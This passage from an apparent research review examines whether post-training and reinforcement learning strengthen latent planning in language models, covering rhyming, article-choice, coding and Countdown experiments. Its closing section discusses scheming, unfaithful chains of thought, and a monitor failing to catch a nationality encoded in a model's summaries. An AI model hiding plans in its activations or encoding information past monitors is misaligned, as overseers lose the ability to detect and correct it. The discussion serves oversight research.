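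0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.23

A post-trained model that rhymes 80% of the time would score 0.41, nearly double the score before post-training, even if it prepared its rhyming lines no better than before.

Rhyming and planning scores were closely related. All of the rhyming measures correlated with how often a model rhymed correctly, but the correlations began to weaken when Maar and colleagues kept only the cases where a model rhymed reliably. They used this filter to study how the measures relate to one another. Applying it to each pair of models before and after post-training, by comparing only prompts on which both versions rhyme reliably, would give a fairer estimate of what post-training adds.

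The way models initially encode words does not explain the difference between the base and post-trained versions. Both versions split words into tokens in the same way, and their internal representations of rhyming words are about equally similar to one another before any processing. The prompt remains a possible explanation. Every model got the same plain text, but the post-trained Gemma 2 9B often followed its couplet with an offer to write another, so it apparently treated the heading as a request. A base model has only learned to continue documents, and many kinds of text could follow a heading like this one.

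The questions about nouns avoid the problem of rhyming skill. They also make the comparison between the two versions fairer, because each prompt began with two solved examples, *a bicycle* and *an airplane*. Steering had a stronger effect in post-trained models on neutral questions, such as one about which large mammal is endangered, where either *elephant* or *whale* would do. There was no clear pattern on questions that pointed clearly to one noun. Maar and colleagues attribute this to plans being spread over more tokens when the question gives more clues.

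Even the result on neutral questions could come from a change in how confident a model is. Suppose *elephant* starts with a logit one unit above that of *whale*, and steering puts it one unit below. If these are the only two answers, the probability of *elephant* falls from 73% to 27%. In a second model, where all differences between logits are twice as large, the same intervention lowers it from 88% to 12%. The second model appears far easier to steer, but the only difference is that it gives a higher probability to whichever answer is ahead.

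### A blueprint or a set of habits

Post-trained models seem to be more confident in this way. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi et al., 2024) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), mainly in the Llama 2 family. On its own text, the RLHF model gave its most probable next token an average probability of nearly 0.9. The base model's average was well below 0.7, both on its own text and on text from other sources.

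Li and colleagues interpret this as a sign of thinking ahead. They reason that an agent can only plan if it can predict what it will do later, and that a model can prepare more easily for a few familiar continuations than for thousands of possible ones. They propose that RLHF models follow an implicit blueprint of fixed phrases with freer text in between.

They looked for such blueprints by sampling 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. RLHF models normally produce less varied text, so they adjusted the sampling until both kinds of model used a similar share of distinct short word sequences. They then aligned the answers with a program that biologists use to compare proteins, and marked any phrase of at least 30 characters that appeared at the same point in at least 20% of the answers.

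Nearly all of the RLHF model's answers to a question about how Python differs from JavaScript contained the same long phrases in the same order. The base model's answers had no such structure. On average across prompts, the most common ten-token sequence appeared in 60% of the RLHF model's answers to a prompt, and about a quarter of the answers shared a 25-token sequence.

These phrases make the text easy to predict, but a model can produce predictable text without planning it. Hanna and Ameisen's imaginary model that only outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on would follow a perfect blueprint without planning. A language model could likewise reach each fixed phrase because the previous one usually leads there, without representing any later phrase in advance. Distinguishing this from planning would require intervening on the model's activations, which Li and colleagues did not attempt.

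Li and colleagues trained linear probes on the base and RLHF versions of Llama 2 7B to predict up to three tokens beyond the next one. The probes were more accurate for the RLHF model than for the base model when each was generating its own text. However, the base model's hidden states also predicted the RLHF model's text better than the RLHF model's hidden states predicted the base model's text. This suggests, as Li and colleagues also say, that the difference is largely due to the RLHF model's text being easier to predict.

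Their argument could also count against the conjecture. Suppose a model learns to begin every answer to a certain kind of question with the same safe opening, because answers with that opening earned high rewards. It no longer has to foresee where an unusual opening might lead, so the reward has reduced its need to plan, much as rewording the accountant sentence removes the need to choose an article.

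### Articles get no better, verbs do

In an appendix, Hanna and Ameisen report results for the base versions of their Qwen-3 models on two of their tasks. The base models were slightly better than the post-trained models at choosing between *a* and *an*. Both versions chose *a* about equally reliably, but base models with 1.7 billion parameters or more were consistently better at choosing *an*.

The puzzles about dogs, which required choosing between *is* and *are*, gave the opposite result. Base and post-trained models both did well when the answer was *are*, but only the post-trained models eventually became reliable at choosing *is*. The base models gave the right number even after the wrong verb, so arithmetic wasn't the obstacle here either.

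Hanna and Ameisen attribute the split to the data. The sentences about professions resemble ordinary pre-training text, while the puzzles about dogs involve arithmetic, which post-training emphasizes. The prompt's instructions don't seem to explain the difference on the verb task. The post-trained models were told to repeat the sentence and complete it, but removing this instruction from the base models' prompt had little effect.

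Li and colleagues offer another reason why base models might do better with articles: RLHF makes a model worse at predicting text by other writers. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a story passage, the base Llama 2 7B averaged 7.6 wrong guesses before the right word and the RLHF version averaged 10.0. In the article task, a model also has to continue someone else's sentence, so a small loss in this ability could hide a small gain in planning.

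Both results concern only the models' output. Hanna and Ameisen did not report circuits for the base models, so we don't know whether those models choose better articles because their planning features are more active or because they better predict which article usually fits.

### Choosing between plans in code

Nainani and colleagues examined the internals of Gemma-2-2B, before and after post-training, as it wrote short Python programs. They expected post-training to strengthen planning because it introduces goals that extend over many steps. They applied their test for planning to the first 60 MBPP problems that the post-trained model solved. The results were clear for 24 problems, with the model planning on 13 and improvising on 11.

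One of the planned solutions sorts a list of pairs by their second element. The code needs a comma after the name of the list, followed by an expression that ends in the index 1. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed features for *1*, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed.

The base model solved all 11 problems on which the post-trained model had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which the post-trained model had planned. If the six failures had been spread at random over the 24 problems, the chance of all six falling among the planned ones would have been about 1 in 78. The pattern is therefore probably real, but it could be because post-training improved planning or because problems that call for planning are harder.

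The choice of problems also puts the base model at a disadvantage. The comparison includes only problems that the post-trained model solves, so that model had to score 100% and the base model could at best tie. If the comparison had included only problems that the base model solves, the post-trained model might have failed some of them.

One problem that the base model got wrong asks for the *n*th tetrahedral number, which is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. The post-trained model had features for the *2* in this formula active before it began writing the formula. The base model had those features too, but it also had features for a minus sign, which led it to the wrong formula 1 + 2(n − 1). When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the minus-sign features, the base model wrote the right formula, so it had apparently prepared both formulas and followed the wrong one.

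In another problem, the models had to arrange a list of digits into the largest possible number. The post-trained model prepared to sort the digits, while the base model prepared to use the function *max* and never sorted them. Suppressing the plan to sort caused the post-trained model to make the same mistake.

Nainani and colleagues conclude that post-training refines planning rather than creating it. The two examples fit that conclusion well, though they come from one small model. Their test may also detect something other than planning. In two of the three planned solutions they describe in detail, the earliest feature they count as part of the plan is in the model's first layer, where the model has done very little processing. Some of these features, as they acknowledge, may respond to several unrelated things, so suppressing one could disturb the program without removing a plan.

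The researchers' tools, at least, shouldn't have exaggerated the gain. The researchers broke both models' activations into features using networks fitted to the base model. If those networks fit the post-trained model poorly, they would be more likely to miss plans there than in the base model.

### How much of this is reinforcement learning

These studies support the view that post-training strengthens planning that begins in pre-training, at least on some tasks. To support the conjecture, they would also have to show that on-policy reward is responsible. All four studies compare a base model with a finished one, and for some of the finished models it isn't clear that an outcome reward played any direct part.

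According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters learned from a larger model in two phases. They first trained on answers from the teacher, Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B, and then went through on-policy distillation. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes their training in the same way.

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning features in these five models. All five had already been trained on text they generated, so to some extent their training had covered the consequences of their own earlier word choices. Yet Hanna and Ameisen describe planning in these models as nascent, and the models did slightly worse on articles than their base versions. This is some evidence that training on self-generated prefixes alone does little for latent planning. The evidence isn't strong, because this training was probably brief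 compared with pre-training, and nothing suggests that it focused on sentences where an early word depends on a later one.

Maar and colleagues report that post-trained models rhyme better than their base versions, without making an exception for Qwen3. If the distilled Qwen3 models also improved, a model can get better at rhyming without an outcome reward of its own. Reinforcement learning could still have contributed through the teacher, whose answers and probabilities may reflect any planning it had learned. Sang and colleagues showed that on-policy distillation can pass on abilities in this way in mathematics, but nobody in these studies checked whether it passes on latent plans.

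Gemma 3 used a different mixture of post-training methods. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes distillation from a large post-trained teacher, along with reinforcement learning with rewards for helpfulness, mathematics, coding, reasoning, following instructions and multilingual ability. A larger gain from post-training in Gemma 3 than in the smaller Qwen3 models would suggest that the reward matters, but only weakly, because the two families also differ in architecture, training data and teachers.

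Qwen3-32B is the one model in the rhyming study without a public base version, so there is nothing to compare it with. It might otherwise have been a more useful case, since it served as a teacher and didn't go through the procedure for small models. Separating the effects of the training stages would require running the same regeneration and article tests on checkpoints saved after each stage, such as SFT, distillation and reinforcement learning.

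These tests might also miss an effect of reinforcement learning because they excluded the models' written reasoning. Qwen3 models can reason in a thinking block before they answer, and their distillation covered answers both with and without it. To study latent planning, Hanna and Ameisen had to switch the thinking off, in the verb task by supplying an empty thinking block. If post-training mainly taught these models to plan inside that block, the tests would have missed most of the improvement.

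## Written plans after reinforcement learning

If training pressures a model to plan, the easiest way for it to do so is to write the plan down before answering. Hanna and Ameisen's tests did not allow this, but reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks usually does, so a model could get the full reward for planning without forming a latent plan.

### How written steps earn a reward

In the game Countdown, a player combines a few numbers with the four basic operations to reach a target. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, which can be solved as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. A model that must answer immediately has to choose most of the solution before it writes the first bracket.

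A model that can write before answering might note that 32 is 8 × 4, so it needs to make 8 from 25, 30 and 3. The 8 is now in the prefix, so the model can look it up at any later step. If it then tries 30 − 25 − 3 and gets 2, it can write that this fails and change the second minus to a plus. By then, giving the final answer takes no foresight, because the model only has to copy it out.

The reward reaches these notes even if the grader looks only at the answer, because GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, work out the effect. Let p be the share of responses with correct reasoning, α the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the chance that incorrect reasoning does so by luck. The average reward is pα + (1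 − p)β. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the average advantages are

(1 − p)(α − β) for correct reasoning

−p(α − β) for incorrect reasoning

With invented values of p = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, these come to +0.48 and −0.12. Correct reasoning becomes more common even though nobody grades it. This result assumes many samples per prompt and α > β.

The same algebra applies to any feature of the text that correlates with success. If responses that begin with a plan succeed more often, training makes the model more likely to begin with a plan. Training would also reinforce a stock phrase that happens to appear in good responses, so an increase in text that looks like planning isn't enough to show that the plans help.

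### Longer reasoning in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, using the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO and no supervised fine-tuning. At each training step, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions from fields such as mathematics and programming. Over 10,400 steps, its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew steadily longer.

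The model also began to reconsider its work more often and to try alternative approaches. At one point in training, it suddenly started using the word "wait" more often. In the example DeepSeek gives, the model squares both sides of an equation several times, then stops, writes that this is an "aha moment" and starts again from the beginning.

DeepSeek used two equally weighted rewards, one for the final answer and one for putting the reasoning between designated tags, although its introduction says the reward depended solely on the final answer. The prompt also told the model to reason before answering, so the model didn't have to discover that doing so was worthwhile. But neither the prompt nor the format reward specified what the reasoning should contain, so the model did learn from the reward to check and backtrack.

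Length is a poor measure of how much the model learned to plan. Both length and accuracy jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek raised the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. The training algorithm may also lengthen responses. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model in a similar way and report in *Ring-Zero* that standard algorithms such as GRPO can give longer responses a disproportionate share of the credit. Their first stage of training deliberately favoured long responses, and the model's reasoning became repetitive and circular.

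Backtracking is also a way of repairing a bad start. A model that planned better might need to write "wait" less often.

### Habits that the base model already has

Gandhi and colleagues investigated why this kind of training works for some models and not others. They trained two 3-billion-parameter base models on Countdown, using PPO with identical settings. Both started with low scores, but after 250 steps Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%.

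Gandhi and colleagues then counted four habits in the models' text: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Even before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. To find out whether the habits mattered, they fine-tuned Llama on solutions in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet displayed them. Reinforcement learning then brought Llama up to Qwen's level or beyond. Fine-tuning on solutions with wrong answers worked just as well, as long as the solutions displayed the habits.

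A control makes this more convincing. When the fine-tuning examples contained equally long stretches of meaningless placeholder tokens, Llama stayed at about 30% to 35%. It could have used those positions for latent computation, as Wu and colleagues' multiplication network did with its extra zeros, but it did not learn to in 250 steps of reinforcement learning. Llama apparently needed the extra positions to contain useful text.

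The changes in these habits during training fit poorly with the idea that reinforcement learning encourages planning. In the Llama model that had learned all four, training strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened setting subgoals and working backwards, the two that most resemble planning. Each of these two persisted when Gandhi and colleagues taught Llama only that habit and backtracking. Countdown has few enough combinations that trying and checking them may be enough, in which case a written plan would add little.

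### Execution first and strategy later

Competition mathematics leaves more room for strategy. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that models learn to carry out steps reliably before they get better at choosing between strategies.

The study separated planning from execution by collecting phrases of three to five words from successful solutions, grouping those with similar meanings, and keeping the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions. These phrases, such as "let's try a different approach", count as planning, and everything else, including arithmetic and formatting, counts as execution.

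Early in training, the models quickly became more certain of the words they used for execution, though this phase was short or missing in stronger models. Later, their planning phrases became more varied while their solutions got longer and more accurate. Wang, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the main cause of each failed solution, and planning and strategy errors fell more than other errors.

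The order makes sense, because a good strategy gets no reward if the arithmetic is wrong. But counting phrases is a rough way to measure planning, since a model can announce a different approach without having one, and an unusually worded plan would be counted as execution. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) presents these results as evidence that a hierarchy of planning and execution can emerge naturally from reinforcement learning, but phrase counts can't establish that.

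Wang, Xu and colleagues also changed the training to give planning phrases more credit. They raised the advantage of each token in such a phrase by a fifth of its absolute value, so +1 became +1.2 and −1 became −0.8. On AIME 2024, this raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 24.9% with ordinary GRPO to 31.0%. The post-trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct rose from 68.5% to 73.1% (the 4.6-point gain is wrongly listed as 5.4 in the results table), while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 8.9% to 8.3%.

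These gains suggest that the planning phrases affect how well the Qwen models learn. However, the main comparisons don't include a model that got the same bonus on a random set of phrases, so the benefit may not be specific to planning. The bonus also favours planning phrases in both failed and successful solutions, which could make the phrases more frequent and varied whether or not they help.

### New plans or more frequent ones

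Reinforcement learning could make a model write good plans more often, or enable it to write plans that the base model would never produce. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these possibilities by giving the base and trained versions of a model many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

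Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of its attempts, and training raises one of these rates to 90% and lowers the other to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 2% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only one.

Yue and colleagues found that, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, trained models solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them with more attempts, usually tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. The researchers conclude that training makes correct solutions more likely without adding new kinds of reasoning, and narrows the range of problems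 a model can solve.

Some of the base models' successes in mathematics could be lucky guesses, since an AIME answer is a whole number below 1,000. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning for the hardest problems that the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had at least one for 5 of 6 problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of 6.

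Wen and colleagues ran the same kind of check on a larger scale and reached the opposite conclusion. They counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, using an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as the judge. By this standard, a trained version of Qwen2.5-32B beat the base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. They confirmed the judge's reliability with manual checks, but if it sometimes marked untidy reasoning as wrong, that would lower the base model's score more. Yue and colleagues' hand counts are too small to settle the disagreement.

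Programming should be a cleaner test, because a program can hardly pass a full set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues report the same crossover in programming, but Wen and colleagues cite another group's work, in which the trained model kept its lead on a recent set of programming problems.

Both sides may be partly right. Tang and colleagues observed two stages in the training of their trillion-parameter model. The first expanded the range of problems the model could solve, and the second, which was much longer, made it more reliable within that range. Bansal and colleagues also found that GRPO expanded the range when they applied it directly to a base model. The result may depend on the model and on how long the training has run.

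The conjecture can hold whether or not training creates new kinds of plan, since pressure to plan could make a rare kind common. But if Yue and colleagues are right about most current training, the reward can only select from plans that the model already writes occasionally, as it did in Men and colleagues' crafting game.

### Carrying on after a mistake

A model that has trained on its own output should also cope better with its own mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how well models do this on a simple task. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. At every turn the model got one word and had to add its number to a running total and report the new total.

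All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. A small chance of error on each turn adds up over a long task, and here the error rate also rose from turn to turn.

Sinha and colleagues suspected that the models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. They rewrote the earlier turns of the conversation to contain a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100. An answer counted as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, whether or not that total was right. Accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Larger models handled long, error-free histories better, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy.

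Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were not affected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to succeed at the task instead of continuing the pattern in the conversation. They also suggest a simpler cause, which is that the models may work out each turn afresh because their thinking from earlier turns is no longer in the conversation. The models' thinking did not refer back to their earlier answers.

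Some of their other results support the simpler explanation. Removing the earlier history also helped models that weren't using thinking. Asking those models to reason step by step and leaving that reasoning in the conversation did not solve the problem. It is also hard to credit reinforcement learning directly, because the Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters learned to think largely by distillation from a larger model.

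The task used by Sinha and colleagues doesn't test planning. They supplied the plan by telling the model which word to look up at each turn, so that they could measure execution separately. The correct total at turn 7 depends on the total at turn 6 and one number from the list. A model that represented nothing about later turns could get a perfect score.

The result is closer to a model recovering after writing *a* by continuing with *bookkeeper*, a skill that reduces the pressure to plan. It is relevant to the part of the conjecture about a model's own prefixes, but not to the part about delayed credit.

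### Does the text replace latent planning?

If a written plan already gives a model most of the available reward, a latent plan can't add much, so the pressure towards latent planning would weaken. Suppose a model succeeds 20% of the time without any plan, 50% with only a latent plan, 90% with only a written plan and 92% with both. Latent planning then raises its success rate by 30 percentage points when it answers at once, but by only 2 points when it writes a plan first.

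Several experiments are consistent with written reasoning replacing latent planning. In Tsilivis and colleagues' parity task, the model learned to write out its intermediate results rather than compute them internally. Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers models could add in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even the very large DeepSeek-V3 could not add more than six. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in text, managed more than 100, and GPT-5 reached 2,176. The text clearly takes over storing intermediate results, but a running total isn't a plan, and none of these experiments measured whether latent planning declined.

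Latent computation may also grow alongside the text, or even take over from it. Early in Gandhi and colleagues' training, Qwen commented on its attempts, noting for example that 8 × 35 is 280, which is too high. Later it tried one combination after another without comment until it found the right one. It still had to recognize a correct result to know when to stop, and presumably did so in its activations. So at least one kind of reasoning moved out of the text during reinforcement learning, although checking a finished calculation takes much less foresight than planning one.

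A limit on length could affect planning in the same way. After the first stage of training, Tang and colleagues chose the shortest correct solution to each problem, had the model remove redundant parts, and fine-tuned the base model on the shortened solutions. A model that has to keep its reasoning short benefits from choosing a good approach before it starts writing. It might learn to do that with latent planning, or it might learn which approach usually works for each type of problem.

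Agents that act over many steps can also either keep guidance in the text or learn to do without it. *SRPO* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method in which the model, after attempting a task, writes a few notes on what went wrong, what to avoid and which subgoals to put first. The model then makes a new attempt without the notes. In on-policy distillation, the same model serves as the teacher and reads the notes while judging that attempt.

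If a note named the noun *accountant*, the student would learn to write *an* before it without seeing any note. As in other distillation, the foresight comes from the teacher, but here the training also removes the written guidance that explained the choice of *an*.

With this method, a model based on Qwen3-8B completed 64.7% of tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 76.8% in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. It also fixed 31.2% of the software bugs in SWE-Bench-Lite. These are good results for a small model, but we can't tell from success rates whether the trained agent represents later steps in advance or has learned better habits for each situation. To find out, researchers would need to change the agent's representation of a later step and check whether its present action changes accordingly.

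When a task allows plenty of writing, written plans probably meet much of the need to plan ahead. The pressure to plan latently should be strongest when a model has to act without writing first, or when training rewards it for leaving out its reasoning.

### Which plans an overseer can read

Whether a plan is written out or latent matters most for scheming, in which a model works towards a secret goal. Hanna and Ameisen point out that researchers who induced scheming in earlier models caught it by reading their chains of thought, a record that latent planning wouldn't leave. They found little complex latent planning in the Qwen-3 models, so models like these would probably have to write down an elaborate scheme, though larger ones may not.

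Reinforcement learning could make oversight easier if it leads models to write out their plans. But rewarding correct answers does not directly encourage a model to write text that people can follow. DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought. DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language when it trained its next model, DeepSeek-R1, and found that this slightly reduced performance.

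Readable text can still mislead. Tang and colleagues compared how comprehensible different models' reasoning was by asking a language model which of two solutions was clearer and had fewer flaws, but that comparison doesn't show whether the written steps produced the answer. Hanna and Ameisen mention examples from Lindsey and colleagues in which a model planned for its answer internally and its chain of thought was unfaithful, meaning that it misrepresented how the model reached that answer. In the MONA loan experiment, a monitor read the model's summaries and missed the nationality encoded in them.

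Overseers would then have to look for the plan in the activations. Hanna and Ameisen propose starting from something a model does, such as refusing a request or making a particular suggestion, and tracing the features that led to it. This kind of tracing is still rare on open models with more than 8 billion parameters, partly because few transcoders are available for large models.
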